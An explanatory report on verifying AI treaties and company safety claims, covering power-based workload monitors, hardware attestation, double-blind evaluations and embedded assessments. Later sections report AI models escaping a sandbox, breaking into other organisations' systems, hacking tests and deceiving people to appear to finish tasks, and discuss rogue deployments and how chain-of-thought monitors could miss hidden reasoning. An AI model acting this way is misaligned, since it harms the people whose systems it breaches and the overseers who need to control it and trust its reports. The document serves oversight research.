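Inspectors also need access to sites the prover never declared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which the verifier can demand to see a site it finds suspicious.

### Listening to the power cable

A chip's electricity supply could reveal work that inspectors can't see. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. At different times during the recordings, the chip was idle, ran a small language model, trained it or did unrelated calculations.

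In earlier studies, software learned to recognise AI training from examples. Its accuracy was 97% or more, but detection could fall below 50% when someone disguised the training in a way the examples didn't cover. Kimpson's method needs no examples of training. The verifier records only the declared work, and a program learns what this normally looks like in five-second windows. The program later flags any window that looks different, and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are flagged.

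Kimpson disguised training in five ways, and the program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained it. In a more realistic test, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes among declared inference. The program detected all 188 episodes that counted for the test, though in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. For those that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

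The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. It raised none during inference, but Kimpson tested less than half an hour of inference, so the true rate there could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even the idle rate would be a serious problem in a large data centre, where 100,000 chips would produce about 12,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which training a large model should produce.

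An alarm means only that the chip is doing something the prover didn't declare. When the chip did unrelated calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The prover therefore has to declare every kind of work it does, and the verifier has to record each one.

The method depends on these reference recordings, and Kimpson tested what happens when they are wrong. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier notices. The verifier gets no warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the recordings are being made, because the program then learns to accept training as normal. When secret training made up only about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the best-disguised training and raised no extra alarms on declared work.

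An honest mistake can also cause a silent failure. In one trial, Kimpson used idle time to set the threshold but left idle time out of the recordings that the program learned from. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes.

The verifier can test for this by having the chip do some training openly. A working monitor flagged all of it, while the one that had missed every episode flagged 0.17%. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss disguised training. When Kimpson put just enough training into the threshold recordings to hide the best-disguised run, the monitor still flagged over 99% of open training. The verifier therefore also needs test cases that resemble the declared work as closely as a disguised run would. Above all, it has to supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. With a threshold set from a short recording on one day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of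 the same kind of work on other days.

These are encouraging results from a small experiment. The model had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and ran on one chip. A company that serves many models would have far more kinds of work to record. Kimpson's disguises also weren't designed to defeat this particular monitor, whereas a state's would be.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing an adaptive prover could fit within a power reading that looks honest. They assumed in the verifier's favour that its meter is perfect and tamper-proof and that the declared work took place. Even so, power draw alone only loosely constrains the amount of computing, because the energy used per operation varies and the meter measures only the total. In the worst case, a reading couldn't rule out hidden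 work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared type of work. This fell to 5.9% of that capacity with the most additional information and restrictions to help the verifier, such as the ability to re-execute the declared work under known conditions.

These are upper bounds, and a real prover might not be able to hide that much. But for the 96,000 chips in the example, 5.9% would still be 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, nearly enough for two forbidden runs.

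The two papers are compatible. In the experiment, the monitor found the disguises that Kimpson tried by looking for unusual patterns in the current. The calculation uses total energy and covers every disguise the hardware might allow. A verifier could use the patterns to decide where to look, but shouldn't treat normal total energy use as proof that no undeclared work ran.

### Six layers that fail for different reasons

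Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. In principle, each could check an agreement by itself. Three use hardware and three use people:

| Layer | How it could expose undeclared work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips keep signed records of what they run | Such features have often been hacked, and repairs may mean replacing the chips |
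| Taps on the network | The traffic between chips doesn't fit the declared jobs | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | The chips use more power or time than the declared jobs need | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the work | Too few people may know, or they may be too loyal |
| Staff interviews | The employees' accounts contradict each other | They may lie well |
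| National intelligence | An agency finds the site or intercepts messages about it | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

In the interviews and whistleblower programmes, verifiers would meet employees regularly in person, so that an employer couldn't easily stop someone from reporting. Employees could also look at parts of the employer's declaration in confidence, since they can't report a false entry they haven't seen. The questions would stay within limits agreed beforehand to protect trade secrets. Intelligence agencies don't need the prover's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them.

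Several layers together can be much stronger than any one of them. If layer 1 detects a violation with probability p₁, layer 2 with probability p₂ and so on, and they fail independently, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₆).

With six layers that each catch half of all violations, the chance that all of them miss one is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

But Baker and colleagues call their layers only "largely independent". Suppose interviews and whistleblowers each have a 30% chance of exposing a violation. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 51%. But suppose half of violating states control their staff so tightly that neither method ever works, while in the other half each works 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each method still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 42%. A third method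 that relies on the same employees would add even less than the second.

Layers of verification also help only if they apply to the site in question, so even six excellent methods for monitoring known data centres would not expose a hidden one. For a hidden site, the verifier might have, for example, a 10% chance of finding it by satellite, a 50% chance of spotting the missing chips in sales records, a 30% chance of hearing from a whistleblower and a 40% chance of learning about it from an intelligence agency. If these chances are independent, the verifier would have an 81% chance of finding the site by at least one of these methods.

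The layers can also protect one another. A state that wants to defeat the security features in its chips needs engineers to find a flaw or alter the design, and any of them might reveal the effort. The teams behind large models have also been big enough to make leaks a real risk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They warn that these numbers could fall as AI automates more of the work, though people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centres.

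So far the six layers are mostly a plan. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined prover could get around the hardware layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on the layers that depend on people, which are the most likely to fail together.

### Small and scattered sites

All of this works best against large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared what is visible from outside at different sizes, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The table combines their findings with the time a site would need for two sizes of training run, again at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip:

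| Chips | Power | Visible cooling | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers, unusual for such a small building | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 9.5 months |

In one test of satellite images, software recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis based on public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the analysis also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried could conceal a site with 10,000 chips, and perhaps even one with 100,000.

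Electricity use does little to reveal small sites, because a 0.1 MW data centre uses about as much as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, which is much harder to hide. But Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might be able to power the site without using the grid.

A site with 1,000 chips would take eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, so small sites are not yet a great worry under that limit. The same site would take a month to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in one of the proposed agreements. Limits have to come down as algorithms improve, and faster chips allow smaller sites to exceed them.

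A prover can also divide a large run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so an agreement that exempts small sites might exempt a forbidden run. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Wherever a missing chip ends up, it leaves a gap in the supplier's list, unless it is a consumer graphics card, which most tracking schemes don't cover.

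Whistleblowers can report a scattered run as easily as a concentrated one, provided enough people know about it. At the 0.3% chance per person assumed earlier, ten people running a small site would give only a 3% chance of a report, compared with 26% for 100 people. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to hold back any AI capability forever. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced models, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap enough to develop unnoticed.

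## Giving access without giving away secrets

Most of the checks described so far would show outsiders things that the prover wants to keep private. For example, Harack and colleagues note that someone who samples a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even though the chip encrypts its memory. So even a power sensor that a verifier installs to find hidden training could also be used to spy on the prover.

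The verifier has secrets too. The example company wrote its own list of 2,000 dangerous requests, so a verifier would want to add some that the company has never seen. If these leak, the company can train its model to refuse exactly those requests. It may do so by accident, because test questions often end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that this had happened with roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator who uses a company's ordinary interface sends it every question in plain text. The alternative is to ask for a copy of the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

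### Showing inspectors part of a site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles a similar conflict through a procedure called managed access. A member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, including a chemical plant full of trade secrets or a military base. The inspected state may clear papers from the offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether certain listed chemicals are present, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It may also ask them to pick some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it withheld is unrelated to a violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

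An AI company could similarly switch off the screens in a data hall while inspectors count the chips. But managed access has had little testing under pressure, since no state demanded a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

For documents and code, the simplest protection is a reading room, where the verifier can study material on the prover's computers but can't take copies away. Harack and colleagues point to Microsoft's transparency centres, where governments can inspect source code, and to a British centre that examined Huawei's telecoms equipment. In the late 2010s, the British centre's oversight board reported that it could not be confident that British networks were running the code the centre's staff had read.

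A verifier can also split its team. A few people read the secrets and give the colleagues who write the report only agreed answers, such as whether a training run stayed under the limit. When the prover is a company, a nondisclosure agreement may be enough to stop those few from revealing what they read. Between rival states, Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. In the extreme case, they would live and work for years at a site with no connection to the outside. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations, but that it might be kept in reserve for a dispute that could otherwise end an agreement.

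### RUSI's framework for outside evaluators

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers the more common case of a company that lets evaluators test its models. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies. Google supported the project.

The framework covers seven risks: someone could steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, get around its safeguards, expose information by accident, steal an evaluator's login, or keep using access that should have ended. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous and permission to ask it questions among the least, although someone could still use the answers to train a copy.

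They then match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, for example, a company can keep the weights in an environment that allows no exports, log the evaluators' sessions and require them to destroy their data afterwards. A contract alone may not be enough. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

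The ratings are only indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents in the framework didn't involve evaluators, so the framework doesn't show how often evaluators cause leaks. It is also mostly about protecting the developer. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, which usually means evaluators work on machines the developer runs and can monitor. This helps protect the weights but leaves the evaluator's questions exposed to the developer. To protect both, the two sides need a machine that neither can see inside.

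### How a chip shows what it is running

A secure enclave is meant to be such a machine. It is a protected part of a processor, and the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip creates the key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so that even the machine's owner can't read the contents. Two parties could each send in their secrets, but first they need to know which software will handle them. They find out through hardware attestation, which Trask and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

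1. At the factory, the chip maker burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The resulting hashes are called measurements.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, a random number the user has just sent, and a new public key for encrypting messages to this enclave. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
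4. The user checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values. Ideally, anyone can calculate these values by building the software from its public source code.
5. If everything matches, the user encrypts the data with the enclave's key and sends it.

If the chip's secrets are safe, the attestation proves that a genuine chip was running a particular program at a particular time, but not that the program is the right test. A program that passes every model also has a valid hash, as does one whose 2,000 questions are all harmless. Somebody still has to read the code and the questions and judge whether they test the claim.

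That is harder when the questions are secret. The company can't tell whether they are fair, and it may fear a trick, such as a test that reports the model's weights a few digits at a time, disguised as scores. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could run its own tests on the other's hidden code. They also call for research on "meta-evaluations", which would check that a private test does what its owner says.

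### Running an audit inside an enclave

In the prototype built for *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the auditor and the developer each check the enclave's hardware attestation, then send in the test and the model respectively, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed message that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The message goes into a public log. If the developer later also serves customers from an enclave, those customers can get signed evidence that their answers come from the audited model. The British centre had no such link between the code it examined and the code in use.

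The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave that couldn't use AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues compared it with the same model on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and on an AI chip:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | AI chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
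| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, a test of a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the AI chip. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. An ordinary processor without an enclave cost 21.7 times as much, which the paper's introduction gives as the enclave's figure. Most of the difference therefore comes from doing without an AI chip, and the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave on a suitable AI chip could bring the total overhead down to about five times.

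To fit the model into the enclave, they also had to compress its weights to 4 bits each, which helps explain its lower test score. An enclave can prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. To make a claim about the full model, an auditor would have to test separately for differences in behavior.

### The pilot with hidden prompts

The prototype used a public model, so a leak would have done no harm. In August 2026, Google took part in a trial where both sides had real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

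The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing research group, tested it on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held in reserve and never run through any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software that managed the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute in 2024 had used only public material.

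Each side is supposed to approve all the code before it runs, but the code that runs Gemini is secret. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting a party hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve the hidden parts without reading them.

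This didn't fully work in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict. Outsiders also couldn't check the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it exactly and comparing hashes, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

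These gaps matter because the cloud provider in the pilot also owned the model under test. Trask and colleagues argue that enclaves are trustworthy because the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to defeat them, but AVERI had to rely partly on the company it was checking. This setup protects well against prompts slipping into training data by accident. It would be weaker against a company determined to cheat, and a future evaluator could improve it by renting the machine from a different company.

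Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it in the pilot. They say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. Larger models would also need enclaves that span many chips. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such methods needed significant efficiency improvements before they could work for frontier models. Nvidia advertises that its newer Blackwell chips can run protected computations across large clusters at close to normal speed. The public learns little about Gemini's safety from the pilot because, according to MINT Research, AVERI reported its findings to Google in confidence.

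### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The prover first commits to its weights by publishing their hash. It then runs the model and produces a short file proving that the declared program, run with those weights, gave this output. The verifier can check the file quickly and learns nothing else about the weights. Brundage and colleagues call the approach promising for both evaluations and claims about training, but producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own method. In 2024, the developers of zkLLM reported that their system could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, a model a hundred times larger would take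 about a day per pass. Newer systems may be faster. In the usual design, the prover also needs to see the verifier's questions to make the proof, so the verifier can't keep them secret from the prover.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

An enclave's attestation identifies the software on one machine, but a claim about a large training run covers thousands of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that all data and instructions to or from the AI chip would pass through. The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into one signed claim, for example that a training run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing the exact number. If anyone tried to open a case, the device would erase its keys and could also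 blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

The same device could enforce rules, for instance by refusing to continue a run that goes over the limit. The chip's owner or a group of states acting together could set these rules. The device might also stop the chip from working unless it installs an update every few months. This would make cheating harder, but a state that accepted it would give other states some control over its computers.

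The cases would have to withstand attacks by governments, and every side would need to be able to examine the design and monitor production. Early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be, according to the proposal. Harack and colleagues estimate that, even with a finished design, chips with new built-in features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the devices wouldn't reveal what happens in data centres without them.

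### A data centre that both sides trust

For rival states, Harack and colleagues instead propose moving the most sensitive checks to a data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a neutral country. This data centre could serve as the trusted machine that re-execution requires.

The prover would send the site encrypted records that match its earlier commitments, and the verifier would send its secret tests. The site would run the tests with code both sides had reviewed, and release only the result. Nothing else could enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines, in case someone tried to seize them.

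In a stricter version, the prover's hardware would encrypt a newly trained model with keys from both sides, so that the prover couldn't use the model until it passed verification. The prover would then have a strong reason to clear up any doubts quickly. But the verifier could delay the use of a valuable model by withholding its key, so the agreement would need rules on when the verifier must release the key.

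Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral data centre could start immediately, but nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a site against the most capable states. They note that no existing civilian AI data centre is believed capable of withstanding a serious attack by such a state. Cutting the site off from all networks would help, but it would make monitoring harder, because the cameras and sensors that each side relies on for reassurance have to send information out. They see the feasibility of a neutral data centre as a major open question for the whole field.

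### Trusting the chip maker

Enclaves and neutral data centres both depend on chips that somebody else designed and made. An attacker who obtains a chip's signing key can forge a report that a machine is running any software the attacker chooses. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems using a device they built for less than $1,000, which reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a prover who owns the data centre has. The chip makers don't promise to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Harack and colleagues also point out that Nvidia didn't design the protection on its Hopper chips, the family used in the Google pilot, to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

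A chip could also contain a backdoor from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a neutral data centre would require confidence in every company along the supply chain, including the makers of memory, and that building this confidence might take years of collaboration. Inspecting the finished chips instead is impractical. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and according to Harack and colleagues, every known way to examine all of them destroys the chip. Destroying a sample reveals little about the rest. If one of 10,000 chips has a backdoor and inspectors take 100 apart, they have a 1% chance of finding it, and one bad chip might be enough to leak a model.

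The risk is easier to accept in a company audit, because a chip maker caught helping one AI developer cheat could lose the trust of its other customers. It is harder to accept between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other's government of influencing its domestic chip makers.

One reply is to run the same check on chips from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes results more reliable but secrets less safe. Suppose each of three makers has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. A false result would go unnoticed only if all three were compromised, a chance of 0.1%. But a single compromised maker could leak the secrets, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 27%.

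Another option is to give the critical tasks to simpler hardware. A device that hashes network traffic doesn't need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could produce it together in an older factory or use chips simple enough to inspect. Harack and colleagues think that developing such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, compared with years for new features in AI chips. They also recommend publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. The devices could establish what traffic entered and left a data centre, but the checks would still have to run on advanced chips.

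Physical security can protect those chips. At a jointly guarded site, seals, cameras and inspectors would make it hard for either side to attach a device like the one used in TEE.fail. Also, a chip with a backdoor can leak secrets only if there is a way to send them out of the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that several layers of standard security might be enough even if the AI chips are insecure. Sealing the site would also make it safer to use chips from several makers, because a compromised chip would have trouble leaking anything and the other chips could be used to expose a false result.

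## Checking safety claims from inside a company

Seals and sensors work well for checking claims about machines, but many safety claims are about what a company does with its models: which tasks its staff give them, who watches them, and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. The evidence is in logs, chat messages and people's memories, which a company can't easily package for an outsider. In an embedded assessment, an outside assessor examines this evidence directly, usually by working in the developer's offices.

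### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Apollo Research points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it happened much earlier in development.

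In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. He called them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. According to GovAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

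A promise of "employee-like" access is too vague to check, because a receptionist and a chief scientist are both employees but have different access. GovAI narrows it to the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments, or to senior researchers who work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend).

Two small assessments had already shown that working on site can be useful. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR called one "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

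In the summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could ask how OpenAI had put its data together and request fuller transcripts when the first set had gaps, but they couldn't question the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. There was also so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

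### How an embedded assessment runs

Suppose a company claims that its staff investigate every serious alarm about its internal AI agents within 24 hours.

The company and the evaluators first agree on what the claim means, including what makes an alarm serious and what counts as investigating it. They also agree on which systems the evaluators may use, how they must protect what they see, how long they will stay and who resolves disputes. GovAI recommends that evaluators get anything else they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. Otherwise the company could refuse requests that might reveal a problem.

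The evaluators then collect documents and gain access to systems. They would want the company's incident reports and a login to its monitoring system, so they can compare the reports with the original alarms. Similarly, when the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank has to provide a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. An AI company may insist that evaluators use its laptops and let its lawyers check their notes before the notes leave the building.

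Interviews can explain what the evaluators find. If eleven alarms went unanswered for three days, an engineer might say that the only person on duty was ill, or mention a second monitoring system whose alarms nobody logs. GovAI notes that employees may tell on-site reviewers more in informal conversation than through official channels. Employees can also be mistaken, so the evaluators would check the records for the second system.

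Next, the evaluators run their own tests. They could trigger a harmless alarm on a Sunday night, without telling the staff on duty, and time the response. The result wouldn't depend on the company's records or on anyone's memory.

The company then reads a draft of the report and can correct factual errors and ask the evaluators to remove secrets. It might reasonably ask them to leave out a monitor's exact settings, but not the finding that eleven alarms waited three days. GovAI wants the right to request redactions to be narrow, so the evaluators would keep control of the text and tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. If the company still disagrees with a finding, it can publish a reply alongside the report.

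Companies have legal reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators in. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. Embedded evaluators' records could end up in court in the same way. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR saw much more than outside evaluators usually do, though only its three weeks at Anthropic were an embedded assessment in GovAI's sense. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.

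METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Because the companies hadn't made a joint claim that METR could try to refute, METR arranged the evidence as in a criminal case, asking whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity.

The opportunity depended partly on whether a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought could miss the model's plans. To assess this, METR relied on information from the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), details of the models' architecture showed that none of the four companies' best models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it out. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Such training could have made it less reliable as a warning.

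METR had some independent evidence about the models' reasoning, from measuring how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning and from experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be. A model that could do long reasoning in secret should score surprisingly well on the benchmarks. The statement about training is much harder to check from a finished model, and because it says "intentionally", it would still be true if a company had trained a model that way by accident.

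METR tested the agents' abilities more directly, using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they completed some tasks that would take people weeks. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

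The tests also produced evidence about the agents' motives. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or otherwise cheated. METR concluded from these cases, and from incidents that companies had reported publicly or privately, that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

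METR found it plausible that internal agents could start a small rogue deployment. It concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made it a priority to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so this second conclusion was likely to become outdated soon after the report came out.

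The terms gave METR more editorial freedom than it had before. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need any company's approval. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed approval for the whole text. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments.

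However, any company could leave the exercise without public notice before approving its information for publication, so readers can't tell whether the four companies in the report were the only ones that started. If companies leave whenever the findings look bad, the ones that stay will look good no matter how many had problems. This possibility weakens METR's conclusion about the industry less than it would weaken praise for a single company, because any company that left would most likely have had worse findings than those METR published.

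Some smaller choices also favoured the companies. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explains these choices in the report and says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

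### Anthropic's claim about the speed of its research

In August 2026, Anthropic made a claim that is much easier to test. It said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the comparison was with the speed of the work without AI. The figure matters because a company whose models help build better models could move faster than outsiders can assess the results.

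METR examined the question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on it full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

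METR could also read the private version of the risk report, which was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From these private figures, METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe this as roughly two instead of less than two.

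METR then made its own estimate using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is larger than this interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, METR got estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. This might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

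Overall, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than METR's, because a model can get better at well-specified tasks without improving as much at open-ended work.

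METR's factor of 2 doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's claim. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, whereas METR compared progress now with progress earlier, whatever the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to only about 1.8 times the old rate. But AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, so the speed-up compared with no AI would be higher. If the rate has tripled, the same 80% gives a factor of 2.6.

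The access therefore let METR test one part of the claim well. METR could compare Anthropic's public wording with its private estimate, and found the wording defensible but more reassuring than the estimate. The access also allowed an independent calculation of the benchmark trend, including models that Anthropic had never released. It was less useful for testing how much of the speed-up came from AI, which Anthropic's own staff disagreed about. In informal Slack polls, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, since someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run.

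Readers have to take more on trust than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions mattered and describe in general terms what was missing, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

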